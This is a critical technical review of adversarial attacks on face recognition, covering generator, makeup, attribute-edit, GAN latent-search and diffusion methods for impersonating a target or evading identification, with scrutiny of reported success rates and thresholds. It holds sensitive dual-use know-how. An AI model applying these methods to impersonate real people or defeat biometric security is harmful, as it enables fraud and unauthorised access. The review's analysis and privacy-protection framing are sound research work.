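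Kakizaki and Yoshida also showed online workers 100 pairs of original and altered images and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The workers answered yes 76.6% of the time. Without the same figure for pairs of unaltered photographs, it's hard to tell how many of the other answers the edits caused.

Their other claim, that such edits exceed what certified defences cover, relies on some impossible distances. A certified defence guarantees that no change smaller than a given radius will alter the classifier's answer, and all the radii they measured were below 630. They report average changes of about 15,000 for hair colour, 3.6 million for glasses and 461 million for makeup. But two colour pictures of the size these classifiers take, 224 by 224 pixels, can differ by at most about 99,000 on this measure. If the reported figures are squared distances, the hair edit is about 121 and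 could fall inside some of the certified regions, while the glasses and makeup edits would still fall outside them.

Training a separate generator for each target person takes more computation as the number of targets grows. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the generator a second input that specifies which target to imitate. When there are very many targets, the "hierarchical" method divides them into groups whose members are unlike one another and trains one generator per group. On ImageNet, 20 generators covered 1,000 classes. The network's last step limits each pixel change to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the change to the image is again small.

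The face experiment used ArcFace as the surrogate and 1,000 LFW faces to impersonate either one target person or five. The table shows impersonation rates on four other recognisers and includes, for comparison, a pixel attack that combines momentum and random resizing.

| Unseen recogniser | Generator, one target | Pixel attack, one target | Generator, five targets | Pixel attack, five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
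| FaceNet | 65.2% | 38.8% | 66.8% | 36.1% |
| CosFace | 56.2% | 21.2% | 49.1% | 16.4% |
| SphereFace | 52.2% | 27.4% | 47.9% | 24.4% |
| MobileFace | 83.5% | 44.3% | 67.8% | 31.9% |

These rates are far higher than those of AdvFaces, but the thresholds differ. Yang and colleagues set each recogniser's threshold where it was most accurate on LFW, not at a fixed FMR. The highest rate, 83.5%, is also based on a single target person. The lead over the pixel attack is more convincing, because both attacks were tested at the same thresholds.

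Yang and colleagues attribute the lead to what the generator learns to draw. On ImageNet, they amplified the masks and fed them to unseen networks without the photographs. The networks' average confidence in the intended class was 0.35 to 0.46 for the generator's masks and less than 0.01 for masks from a momentum attack. The generator's masks evidently contained features that different networks use to recognize the class. A generator trained on faces may similarly learn to draw faint versions of the target person's features.

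### Makeup

Makeup lets an attacker make a large, visible change to a face without arousing suspicion. *Adv-Makeup* (Yin et al., 2021) trains a generator that paints eyeshadow and leaves the rest of the face alone. The attack loss is again 1 minus the similarity to the target person. To help the attack transfer, the generator is trained with meta-learning, in which it repeatedly adapts to some of the surrogates and then has to fool another that was left out of that step. The paper reports success against commercial systems, but the attack did poorly in later re-tests by competitors.

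Ordinary makeup can also disrupt face recognition, so a test of a makeup attack needs a control. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) uses random makeup as its control. A makeup artist copied digitally designed patterns onto volunteers' faces. The recogniser identified the volunteers in 47.6% of video frames without makeup, 33.7% with random makeup and 1.2% with the adversarial makeup. Random makeup thus accounts for 13.9 percentage points of the drop, and the choice of pattern for another 32.5. However, the recogniser missed more than half of the frames even without makeup, so it was a weak test of the attack.

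AMT-GAN, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, transfers makeup to the whole face. It involves photographs of three people. The source face belongs to the user, a reference photograph supplies the makeup style, and a third photograph shows the target person whom recognisers should see. With K surrogates, the attack loss for one image is essentially

L_adv = (1/K) Σ ( 1 − cos[ F_k(x_t), F_k(T(G(x, y))) ] )

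where x is the source face, y the reference, x_t the target person's photograph and F_k the k-th surrogate. T sometimes resizes the image or adds noise, for the same reason as the random transformations in pixel attacks. Another loss compares the colours of the lips, eye shadow and skin with those in the reference photograph.

Makeup-transfer networks train without paired photographs of the same face with and without a given style. Instead, the generator applies the makeup, then removes it using the original photograph as the reference, and should reproduce the original face. The attack interferes with this training because the adversarial changes can also mislead the generator, so the face it reconstructs may differ from the original.

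To solve this, Hu and colleagues add a second network that cleans the image before the generator converts it back to the original. This network learns to keep the makeup while restoring the image's similarity to the source face, as measured by the surrogate models. The generator can then learn makeup transfer and the attack together. They use the cleaning network only during training, because applying it to the final image would undo the attack.

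Hu and colleagues tested AMT-GAN on open recognisers and on services from Face++, Aliyun and Microsoft, and reported gains of about 4% to 60% over earlier attacks. The upper end of that range mostly reflects how poorly the weakest earlier attack performed.

### Privacy protection and impersonation

Makeup suits the privacy setting because people want to look good in the photographs they post of themselves. Visible noise or a strange patch would spoil the photograph even if it fooled every recogniser. Users can always alter their own pictures, but Hu and colleagues also point out that the alternative, poisoning a tracker's training photographs or gallery, requires a way to get altered images into those collections.

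AMT-GAN is trained with an impersonation loss. Hu and colleagues define protection as getting a recogniser to match the user's photograph to the target person. The same image could therefore serve a user hiding from a tracker or an impostor claiming to be the target, though the two need different results.

A user who wants to protect their photos needs dodging, meaning that the recogniser no longer matches the altered image to them. Successful impersonation, which is what an impostor needs, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the user's and the target person's embeddings are at right angles and the altered image falls halfway between them. It is then 45 degrees from each, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both. A recogniser with a threshold of 0.35 matches it to both people, so the impersonation succeeds but the user can still be found. The reverse also happens, when an image doesn't match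 the target person but has moved far enough from the user to protect them. The attack success rate for impersonation can therefore overestimate or underestimate protection.

An impostor may need only one successful image, but someone hiding from a tracker needs all their photographs protected, because the tracker needs only one that leads back to them. If they have 100 photographs online and a protection rate of 80%, about 20 still identify them. Using a real person as the target adds another problem, because if that person is in the tracker's gallery, the user's photographs may end up in that person's file. Pure dodging avoids this because it doesn't push the image towards any particular person.

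### Objections to makeup transfer

AMT-GAN's main practical drawback is that it needs a reference photograph. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage because users can choose any makeup style, but a user who can't query the target model can't check whether an attack using that style will transfer to it. Among later makeup methods, text-guided makeup in StyleGAN replaces the photograph with a written description, and DiffAM uses a diffusion model for makeup transfer. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) singles out optimising latent codes as especially effective for makeup attacks.

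A second complaint, made in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Khedr, Xiong and He, 2023), is that AMT-GAN tends to produce better images for women. The paper attributes this to a gender imbalance in the makeup photographs used for training, but makes the point in passing and doesn't measure the gap. The training set has 2,719 images with makeup and 1,115 without. More photographs of men would improve the image quality, but they wouldn't help a man who doesn't want to appear in makeup. Even flawless makeup could make him more conspicuous than a slightly worse edit of another kind.

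Visible artefacts are the oldest objection to these methods. Hu and colleagues found Adv-Makeup's changes abnormal and noticeable, especially when the source and reference styles were very different. Their own method leaves the change visible but organises it so that a large alteration looks like a coherent style. This seems right for a stranger scrolling past, but the user's friends are a harder test because they know what the person normally looks like.

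### Attribute edits

Attribute edits change features such as a smile, glasses or skin tone, so they don't depend on makeup. SemanticAdv (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) changes one attribute at a time. An editing network alters that attribute in the source face, and the attack then searches for a blend of the original and edited faces that fools the surrogate.

*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) edits five attributes together in StyleGAN's latent space: smiling, glasses, a moustache, blur and pale skin. Each attribute corresponds to a direction in that space, and a small network adds noise to the direction. The network's input is the difference between the surrogate's internal features for the source face and those for the target person, so the noise depends on the pair. The attack loss is 1 minus the similarity to the target person, and a second loss keeps each noisy direction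 close to the original. At each step, the method updates only the attribute that helps the attack most, and it rebalances the two losses during training.

Jia and colleagues tested their attack and several competing ones on 1,000 source-target pairs from each of two photograph datasets, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. They used two of three recognisers as surrogates and attacked the third. The table gives impersonation rates at an FMR of one in 100, with the FFHQ figure first.

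| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack with momentum | 21.0% / 26.8% | 11.9% / 21.7% | 3.4% / 4.6% |
| AdvFaces | 33.0% / 31.4% | 26.0% / 36.4% | 13.2% / 21.6% |
| Adv-Makeup | 15.1% / 10.8% | 19.0% / 14.6% | 8.8% / 10.5% |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5% / 10.3% | 13.9% / 19.4% | 5.8% / 9.0% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3% / 44.3% | 49.9% / 50.2% | 31.9% / 31.8% |

AdvFaces, the oldest generator in the table, beats both Adv-Makeup and SemanticAdv in every column. Looking natural evidently isn't enough to make an edit transfer well. Adv-Makeup can alter only the area around the eyes and SemanticAdv only one attribute, which may be too restrictive. Adv-Attribute's two most elaborate components, attribute selection and loss rebalancing, contribute little to its lead. Removing either lowers its success rates by at most 3.8 percentage points. The rest of the lead presumably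 comes from combining several attributes and adding the noise in latent space.

Jia and colleagues also attacked two recognisers trained to resist adversarial images. Adv-Attribute succeeded 53% to 63% of the time on one and 26% to 34% on the other, which they take as evidence that training against pixel noise gives little protection from attribute edits. This is weak evidence about the defence, because the first recogniser may simply accept strangers more readily. A single large gradient step on the pixels succeeded 20% to 26% of the time on that recogniser, compared with at most 5.1% on the ordinary ones. Jia and colleagues used its original threshold and don't give the false match rate at that threshold.

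Khedr and colleagues' method, SAA-StarGAN, chooses which attribute to edit for each face. It changes the face's 40 attributes one by one with StarGAN and uses the surrogate to measure how far each change moves the embedding. It then edits the attribute with the largest effect by blending features from two StarGAN layers, adjusting the blend to bring the face's embedding closer to the target person's. The method also has a mode that Khedr and colleagues call black-box, but it isn't query-free because it tries 100 blends and picks the best using the attacked model's scores.

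In transfer tests on nine recognisers at an FMR of one in 1,000, SAA-StarGAN's impersonation attacks succeeded 31.5% to 54.3% of the time with FaceNet as the surrogate and 27.6% to 80.5% with ArcFace. The 80.5% figure, which appears in the abstract, comes from a recogniser with the same type of backbone as the surrogate. The abstract also reports a lead of 35.5 percentage points over SemanticAdv, but a pixel attack with momentum reached 69.7% on the same recogniser. Averaged over all nine, SAA-StarGAN leads the momentum attack by about 8 points with ArcFace as the surrogate and 17 with FaceNet. Editing two attributes instead of one mostly lowered the success rate, so a larger change to the face didn't mean better transfer.

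The two papers disagree about SemanticAdv. Jia and colleagues report that it fooled FaceNet in 5.8% to 9.0% of attempts with two surrogates, whereas Khedr and colleagues report 30.4% with one surrogate and a nominally stricter threshold. Differences in the photographs, the version of FaceNet and the implementation could contribute. Because competitors' re-tests of an attack can differ by a factor of three or more, and most of the recognisers date from 2015 to 2019, all these percentages are best treated as historical results. Later attacks search StyleGAN codes or steer a diffusion model for each face, but they still rely on the same basic loss, a surrogate's similarity to the target person.

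It is also uncertain whether people would still recognise the edited faces. Jia and colleagues state that their attribute edits preserve identity, and they assess image quality with automatic measures of realism and pixel change. Khedr and colleagues use structural similarity, on which SAA-StarGAN's single-attribute edits score between 0.82 and 0.85. None of these measures tests whether people can identify the person in the picture. An edit that makes a recogniser misidentify a face may well mislead a person too. The doubt is greater for SAA-StarGAN because it picks the attribute that changes the embedding most, and the 40 available include gender.

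## Searching the latent space of a face GAN

AdvFaces, AMT-GAN and similar attacks require a generator trained specifically to fool a surrogate. An attacker can skip that training by using an ordinary face generator with fixed weights and searching for a latent code that produces a face that fools the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues did this in GenAP (generative adversarial patch), an early attack designed for the query-free setting. GenAP lies between patch attacks and whole-face attacks because the generator draws a complete face, but the attacker uses only the part inside an eyeglass frame or a respirator mask and keeps their own photograph everywhere else.

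### How pixel patches overfit

Xiao and colleagues began with ordinary patches, made by directly optimising the pixels inside the frame. They used momentum and random transformations. The patches usually fooled the surrogate, but results on other recognisers suggested overfitting to it.

How well the patches transferred depended too much on where the search started. With ArcFace as the surrogate and photographs from CelebA-HQ, patches that started from the attacker's own features succeeded at impersonation on CosFace, an unseen recogniser, 36.75% of the time, compared with 49.75% for patches that started from the target person's features. Both versions fooled ArcFace in every attempt, so the attacker could not tell from the surrogate which would transfer better. The limit on pixel changes applies to the distance from the starting image, so it may have prevented the first search from finding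 some of the better patches, but Xiao and colleagues report that removing the limit made that search worse.

On 200 pairs of LFW photographs, impersonation success on CosFace and FaceNet rose as the limit on pixel changes was gradually raised to about 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, then fell at higher limits. Every patch allowed under a lower limit is still allowed under a higher one, so the fall must come from the search settling on patches that suit ArcFace but not the other recognisers.

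### Capacity and regularity

GenAP restricts the search to patches that a face generator can draw. Let x_s be the attacker's photograph, G(z) the generated face and M a mask that is 1 inside the frame and 0 outside. The attack image is then

x = x_s ⊙ (1 − M) + G(z) ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. The attacker starts from a random z and changes it to bring the surrogate's embedding of x closer to the target person's or, for dodging, to move it away from the attacker's own. The objective needs no separate penalty for unnatural faces, because the generator supplies the constraint.

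The images a generator can produce form a manifold, which is like a curved surface inside the much larger space of all possible images. Xiao and colleagues want this manifold to have enough capacity, meaning it contains patches that fool the surrogate. They also want regularity, meaning the surrogate and the unseen recogniser respond to its images in related ways. They expect a face generator to provide regularity because different recognisers should respond similarly to eyes and eyebrows, even if they respond differently to arbitrary pixel patterns.

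This form of regularisation works mostly by excluding combinations of pixels that don't look like part of a face. It doesn't depend on having fewer numbers to adjust. ArcFace receives a crop with 37,632 colour values, so a frame covering a fifth of the crop would contain about 7,500, fewer than the 9,216 numbers in StyleGAN's W+ space.

### Results on unseen recognisers

Xiao and colleagues selected 400 pairs of photographs for impersonation and 400 for dodging from each of two datasets, CelebA-HQ and LFW. They used ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet in turn as the surrogate, and tested the attack on the other two and on the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun. For the open recognisers, they used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on LFW, but they don't state the thresholds for the services. Every Aliyun result is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that they sent that service only 200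 pairs.

The table gives impersonation rates for the eyeglass frame on CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The tests were digital, and a small trial with printed frames followed.

| Attack | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's features pasted in | 47.25% | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.25% | 9.0% |
| Pixel patch, starting from the attacker | 100% | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
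| Pixel patch, starting from the target | 100% | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.5% |
| GenAP | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.0% |

GenAP beats the better pixel patch by 8.5 to 12 percentage points on every unseen recogniser. Adding random transformations lowered its success rate on CosFace to 53.0% and barely changed it on Face++, where it was 35.0%. These transformations usually help pixel attacks, so the generator may already provide most of the same benefit.

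The rates are lower in identification, where the gallery also contains another photograph of the attacker. The altered image must be closer to the target person than to anyone else, including the attacker, and GenAP achieved this 34.25% of the time on CosFace and 27.5% on FaceNet. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success. Xiao and colleagues describe only one photograph of each target person, so they apparently compared the altered image with the same photograph that had guided the attack, whereas a real system would usually hold a different one.

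For dodging, GenAP reached 79.75% on Face++ and 99.0% on Aliyun, compared with 16.25% and 73.5% for the pixel patch. However, the dodging tests have no control, such as a frame cut from an unrelated person's face. An unrelated forehead often fooled FaceNet in the GaP experiments, so GenAP's 93.75% on FaceNet is probably due partly to the mere presence of foreign features. The comparison is also in some doubt because the main text gives the pixel patches a limit of 40, while according to the appendix they had no effective limit in dodging. If the appendix is right, the pixel patches had the same freedom that had reduced their transfer in impersonation.

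### Pasting in the target person's features

The first row of the table comes from a control that uses no surrogate or optimisation. Xiao and colleagues cut the eyeglass region out of the target person's photograph and placed it on the attacker's. On every unseen recogniser, this pasted region did slightly better than the pixel patch that started from the attacker's features. An attacker can therefore achieve some impersonation without any model's gradients, although the control had an advantage because its pixels apparently came from the comparison photograph.

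GenAP beat pasting by 8 to 21 percentage points in the table. Xiao and colleagues conclude that GenAP does more than reproduce the target's features and finds ones that fit the rest of the attacker's face. The margin was smaller against Face++ on LFW, where GenAP succeeded in 21.25% of attempts and pasting in 17.75%, a difference of 14 pairs out of 400.

With FaceNet as the surrogate, the advantage over pasting almost disappears. In this table, the CelebA-HQ figure comes first and the LFW figure second.

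| Attack | ArcFace | CosFace | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's features pasted in | 47.25% / 41.5% | 37.0% / 31.0% | 24.25% / 17.75% | 9.0% / 2.5% |
| Pixel patch, starting from the target | 30.0% / 16.5% | 33.0% / 24.5% | 17.25% / 6.5% | 5.0% / 1.5% |
| GenAP | 27.5% / 24.5% | 24.5% / 24.25% | 12.5% / 9.0% | 6.0% / 3.5% |

On CelebA-HQ, GenAP did worse than the pixel patch on three of the four unseen recognisers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this exception but don't discuss the fact that pasting beat GenAP in seven of the eight comparisons. An attacker with only FaceNet would have done better to skip the optimisation, but couldn't have found this out without queries.

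Limited capacity explains a little of this. GenAP fooled FaceNet, its surrogate, 90.25% of the time on CelebA-HQ, compared with 97.75% for the pixel patch. But it fooled CosFace only one time in four, so the attack was mainly failing to transfer. The respirator mask gave a similar result, with GenAP at 19.5% on ArcFace and the pixel patch at 37.0%. Regularity must therefore depend on which recognisers the attacker pairs as well as on the generator. In dodging, GenAP beat the pixel patches even with FaceNet as the surrogate.

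### Does the generator need to know faces?

To find out why GenAP transfers, Xiao and colleagues replaced its generator and search space. The results are again impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ with ArcFace as the surrogate. The "noise" inputs are extra random numbers that StyleGAN uses for fine detail such as strands of hair.

| Generator | Search space | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
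|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, random weights | W+ and noise | 26.25% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | W+ and noise | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.75% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W+ and noise | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W+ | 100% | 57.5% | 46.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | W | 95.75% | 47.75% | 38.25% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | Z | 41.75% | 11.25% | 8.0% |
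| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | Noise | 20.75% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| ProGAN, trained on faces | Its only latent space | 67.5% | 23.75% | 21.25% |

The car generator provides the best evidence about why patches transfer. It has the same basic design as the face generator, and its patches fooled ArcFace almost as often, so it doesn't lack capacity. But only about one in ten of its patches worked on the other recognisers. Searching a generator's latent space is evidently not enough to make a patch transfer, and the training photographs matter a great deal.

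Results from the weaker face generators support this reading. ProGAN, an older GAN, often failed on ArcFace, but its success rate on CosFace was still 35% of its rate on ArcFace. The figure was 27% for StyleGAN2's Z space and 10% for the car generator. The patches from these face searches therefore transferred better than the car patches, even though the searches succeeded less often.

This doesn't quite prove that face-like features cause the transfer. A success rate records only whether each image passed the threshold, so the car patches may have passed ArcFace's threshold narrowly while the face patches passed it by a wide margin. The face patches would then have had more similarity to lose on another recogniser. Average similarity scores on ArcFace would show whether this happened, but the ablation doesn't report them. The car patches also covered the attacker's eyes with something that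 wasn't a face. Their 9.5% on CosFace is far below the 31.0% of even the weakest pixel patch, which used momentum without random transformations, so damage to the face may explain part of the difference.

GenAP may transfer because its patches resemble the target person's features, fitted to the attacker's pose and lighting, and not because face-like patterns in general affect different recognisers similarly. A generator trained on faces, unlike the car generator, can approximate the target's eyes and eyebrows, and just pasting in the real ones worked 37% of the time on CosFace.

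An additional experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, partly supports this. Xiao and colleagues placed a patch over a quarter of each picture and tried to make classifiers assign it to a chosen class. When they set the generator to draw that class and searched for the best example, the patches succeeded 78% to 85% of the time on unseen classifiers. Without this setting, the patches succeeded 24% to 27% of the time, no better than pixel patches. But they also fooled the surrogate only 33% of the time, so the weak result partly reflects the search's failure to find good patches.

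The dodging results suggest that GenAP's advantage doesn't come only from resembling the target, since dodging has no target person to copy. With ArcFace as the surrogate, GenAP's dodging rate on CosFace was 61.0%, about twice the pixel patch's 29.75%. Running the same test with a car generator would have been a useful comparison. The claim that facial features transfer better than other patterns has good support, but the benefit of staying on a learned manifold is harder to separate from the benefit of resembling the target.

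The ablation shows surprisingly little trade-off between capacity and regularity. W worked much better than Z on both the surrogate and the unseen recognisers, although their codes are the same length. W+ allows stranger faces than W but still transferred better. This may be because the viewer and the recogniser see only the part of the generated face inside the frame, so a distorted chin or hairline doesn't matter, whereas it would in a whole-face attack.

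### CLIP2Protect and text-guided makeup

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) extends the latent search to the whole face and uses it for privacy. The user supplies a photograph and a short description of a makeup style, such as "red lipstick", and the method searches for a StyleGAN2 latent code whose image shows the same person in that makeup but misleads recognisers. Unlike AMT-GAN, it needs no reference photograph of the makeup and no new training for each target person.

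Before the search can begin, the generator has to reproduce the user's photograph. An encoder network estimates a latent code for the photograph, but the face generated from that code may differ noticeably from the user's. The method therefore keeps the code fixed and slightly retrains the generator on that one photograph. In an example from LFW, this raised Face++'s confidence that the reconstruction matched the original from 62.38 to 98.96 out of 100. Retraining also matters for measurement, because if a recogniser already fails to match the reconstruction to the user, the method could be credited with dodging before the attack has started.

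The search then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = a·L_adv + b·L_clip + c·L_latent

For a surrogate F, a user's photograph x and a target person's photograph x_t, the adversarial loss works out as

L_adv = cos( F(G(w)), F(x) ) − cos( F(G(w)), F(x_t) )

so the search moves the face away from the user and towards the target at the same time. That is closer to what a user needs than AMT-GAN's loss, which only rewards similarity to the target. Even so, the search can reduce the difference by approaching the target while the image still matches the user.

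The text loss uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with captions, which places images and text in a shared embedding space. Let ΔT be the step from the embedding of the word "face" to that of the makeup description, and ΔI the step from the original photograph to the altered one. Then

L_clip = 1 − cos( ΔI, ΔT )

is small when the picture has changed in the direction that the words describe. Shamshad and colleagues compare directions because matching the picture to the text directly would push the whole image towards the described style.

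The last loss, L_latent, is the distance between the new latent code and the original. It applies only to StyleGAN's later layers. The search leaves the earlier layers unchanged because altering head shape or pose could make the user look like another person.

Shamshad and colleagues used three of four recognisers as surrogates for attacks on the fourth. The table gives impersonation rates for 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs, averaged over four target people.

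| Attack | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.7% |
| Pixel attack with momentum | 45.8% | 25.0% | 2.6% | 45.9% |
| AMT-GAN | 77.0% | 35.1% | 16.6% | 50.7% |
| CLIP2Protect | 81.1% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 75.3% |

CLIP2Protect averaged 64.9% and AMT-GAN 52.8% across these tests and four more on LADN, a makeup dataset. The photographs of the target people used for comparison were not the ones that guided the attack, which makes the tests more realistic than GenAP's.

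The first row shows that the thresholds were lenient. Shamshad and colleagues set them for an FMR of 1%, yet MobileFace matched 12.7% of unaltered photographs to the target people. *Adv-TGD* reports a similar 13.6% for the same model on unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs. The nominal FMR evidently doesn't hold for these photographs and targets, so a small part of the 75.3% would have matched without any attack. On IR152, the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.167, which accepts two faces whose embeddings are up to 80 degrees apart.

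CLIP2Protect did better at dodging. In the supplement, Shamshad and colleagues report an average rate of 80.4% in verification, compared with 72.4% for TIP-IM, an attack that adds noise to pixels. They don't give the rate for reconstructed photographs without the attack, so the contribution of reconstruction errors is unknown, though the retraining step should keep it small.

The protection looks weaker in identification tests. In a gallery of 500 people from LFW, the user's own photograph failed to rank first in 82.2% of searches, but it was missing from the top five in only 58.5%. An investigator who checked the top five candidates would therefore still find the user about 42% of the time.

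The weight on the latent loss controls how far the face may move from the original. When Shamshad and colleagues lowered it in steps from its strongest setting to zero, the success rate rose from 31.2% to 93.6%. Success kept rising as the limit loosened, whereas GenAP's pixel patches had transferred less well once their limit grew too large. The images also became less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of altered and real images and is lower for realistic ones, rose from 11.6 to 43.2. FID doesn't measure whether the user remains recognisable, so it can't show how much of the extra protection came from changing who the person appears to be.

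The choice of makeup mattered much less. Five descriptions, from pale makeup to pink eyeshadow, gave success rates of 74.1% to 79.2%. This suggests that the words mainly determine how the changes look, and that the attack fools the unseen recogniser mainly because of the surrogates' gradients.

For Face++ and the Chinese company Tencent's face comparison service, Shamshad and colleagues report only average confidence scores. CLIP2Protect had the highest averages, with a best result of 45.6 out of 100 on Tencent, but an average doesn't show how many images passed a given threshold. CLIP2Protect is slow, taking around 70 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics processor. AMT-GAN takes less than a second per photograph but needs about 13 hours of training for each new target person.

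A follow-up by the same group suggests that a pretrained generator may be unnecessary. In *Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection via Untrained Neural Network Priors*, Shamshad et al. optimise an untrained network to produce a single protected photograph that resembles the source. They report better results than earlier methods in verification and identification. GenAP's generator with random weights failed badly, but the attacker could change only its latent inputs, and nothing pushed the output towards a face. In the newer method, the source photograph supplies the facial features. The two results are compatible if transfer depends on the picture containing a plausible face, whether that face comes from a pretrained generator or the source photograph.

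### TCA² and augmented surrogates

*Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents TCA², an impersonation attack that uses text to control features other than makeup, such as hair or expression. It trains a small fusion network to produce the latent code rather than adjusting the code directly. The network's inputs are the source face's StyleGAN2 code, CLIP's embedding of the text description and the surrogate's class probabilities for the target person. Using class probabilities is a limited return to the older label-based approach, since they help guide the fusion network but the attack loss still compares embeddings.

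TCA² also combines three losses. The first measures how well the image fits the description, the second uses a neural network to measure visible differences from the source photograph, and the third concerns similarity to the target person. As printed, the formula adds this similarity to a total that the method minimises, which would drive the face away from the target. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

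To improve transfer, Li and colleagues augment both the data and the models. They randomly resize and pad the target person's photograph, which makes the attack less likely to overfit to that one picture. Attacks based on input diversity usually transform the adversarial image instead. To augment the models, Li and colleagues use meta-learning, as Adv-Makeup does, and randomly choose which surrogate to leave out at each step.

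The model augmentation had a much larger effect than the data augmentation. Without the data augmentation, success on celebrity photographs fell from 73.1% to 64.3% on MobileFace and from 42.3% to 40.6% on FaceNet. Without the model augmentation, it fell to 14.3% on MobileFace and 20.7% on FaceNet. It is unclear from the ablation whether the version without model augmentation still used several surrogates in an ordinary ensemble or only one, so the drop could come from losing the meta-learning, the variety of surrogates or both.

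In the main comparison, Li and colleagues attacked each of four recognisers using the other three. They took 1,000 source photographs from each of two datasets, one of celebrities and one of female Korean pop singers. The table gives impersonation rates at a nominal FMR of 1%, with the celebrity dataset first. Adv-Diffusion is a competing attack that uses a diffusion model.

| Attack | MobileFace | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet |
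|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack with momentum | 59.9% / 56.2% | 70.4% / 65.6% | 39.0% / 37.7% | 34.9% / 32.5% |
| Adv-Diffusion | 72.3% / 65.6% | 80.1% / 83.8% | 52.9% / 52.0% | 36.1% / 36.0% |
| TCA² | 73.1% / 65.6% | 78.4% / 82.3% | 53.7% / 53.5% | 42.3% / 39.6% |

TCA² averages 61.1% over the eight tests and Adv-Diffusion 59.8%. TCA² clearly leads Adv-Diffusion only on FaceNet and does slightly worse on IRSE50. It beats the pixel attack by an average of 11.6 points. In the same comparison, Latent-HSJA's images reached only 12.6% to 37.2%, which supports the suspicion that images optimised through queries to one recogniser transfer poorly.

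The four recognisers may have been unusually similar, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned them all on the two datasets used in the tests. The surrogates and the supposedly unseen recogniser had therefore learned from many of the same faces. In the CLIP2Protect experiments, a momentum attack fooled FaceNet only 2.6% of the time on CelebA-HQ, compared with 34.9% on a subset of that dataset in Li and colleagues' tests. Different attack settings could also have contributed, but shared fine-tuning should help every transfer attack in the table.

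The row for unaltered photographs is harder to trust. Its match rate on MobileFace is 12.68%, the same as in *CLIP2Protect*, despite the different target people and the fine-tuning. A rate of 3.80% also appears in both papers, but for different recognisers. These could be coincidences, but the row is still a poor basis for estimating how many faces would match without an attack.

Li and colleagues also tested Face++ and Aliyun. They report higher average confidence scores than Adv-Diffusion's but no success rates, so their results can't be compared with GenAP's success rates of 34.25% and 17.0% on the same services.

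## Adversarial faces from diffusion models

Adv-Diffusion, which came within about a point of TCA² in those tests, steers a diffusion model instead of searching StyleGAN's latent space. With a GAN, the attacker mostly adjusts the input code. A diffusion model works in many steps, which gives the attacker more places to intervene: the latent grid, the individual denoising steps, the text or other information that guides the network, and the network's weights. The choice matters because the surrogate's gradients have to be passed back to whatever the attacker adjusts, and the path can be much longer for some of these options.

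### Where an attack can act

The most direct method is to adjust the latent itself. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does this with FLUX.1, an open image generator. The user describes an edit in words, such as adding glasses or lipstick, and the model generates the edited face. Late in that process, the attack decodes the latent into a picture, compares it with the target person using three surrogates, and adjusts the latent to raise the similarity scores. The gradients pass through the surrogates and the decoder but skip the large denoising network, which saves memory. However, the latent can drift away from anything the network would have generated. Flux-Guard therefore keeps an unattacked copy of the picture, penalises visible differences from it, and weakens the attack as those differences grow.

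*Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) spreads the attack over the denoising steps. At any step, the network can estimate the finished latent. Adv-Diffusion decodes that estimate, computes the gradient of its similarity to the target person, and pushes the latent slightly in that direction before the next step. Here too, the gradient does not pass through the denoising network. But the network processes the latent again after each push, which can make an odd change look natural and may also undo part of the attack. The attacker also gives the model the source face's eyes, nose and mouth as fixed context, so most of the change appears in the hair and the surroundings. Two images took 62 seconds on a consumer graphics card. DiffAIM, the attack in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), also adds identity gradients during denoising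 and penalizes changes to the structure of the face.

The attacker can also change the information that guides the network. *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a photograph into a code for high-level features, such as face shape and expression, and a noise map for the remaining detail. The attack keeps the noise map and changes the code within a limit. Because the network uses the code at every denoising step, an exact gradient has to pass through all of them. To save computation, the attack uses far fewer steps when searching for the code than when generating the final image. A faster version estimates the result from a single step and takes half the time, but its average success rate on CelebA-HQ is 63.4%, compared with 72.2% for the full method.

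Text can also guide the network, but a sentence describes a face too loosely to specify a particular person. Attacks therefore tend to use text to control appearance and apply the identity gradients elsewhere.

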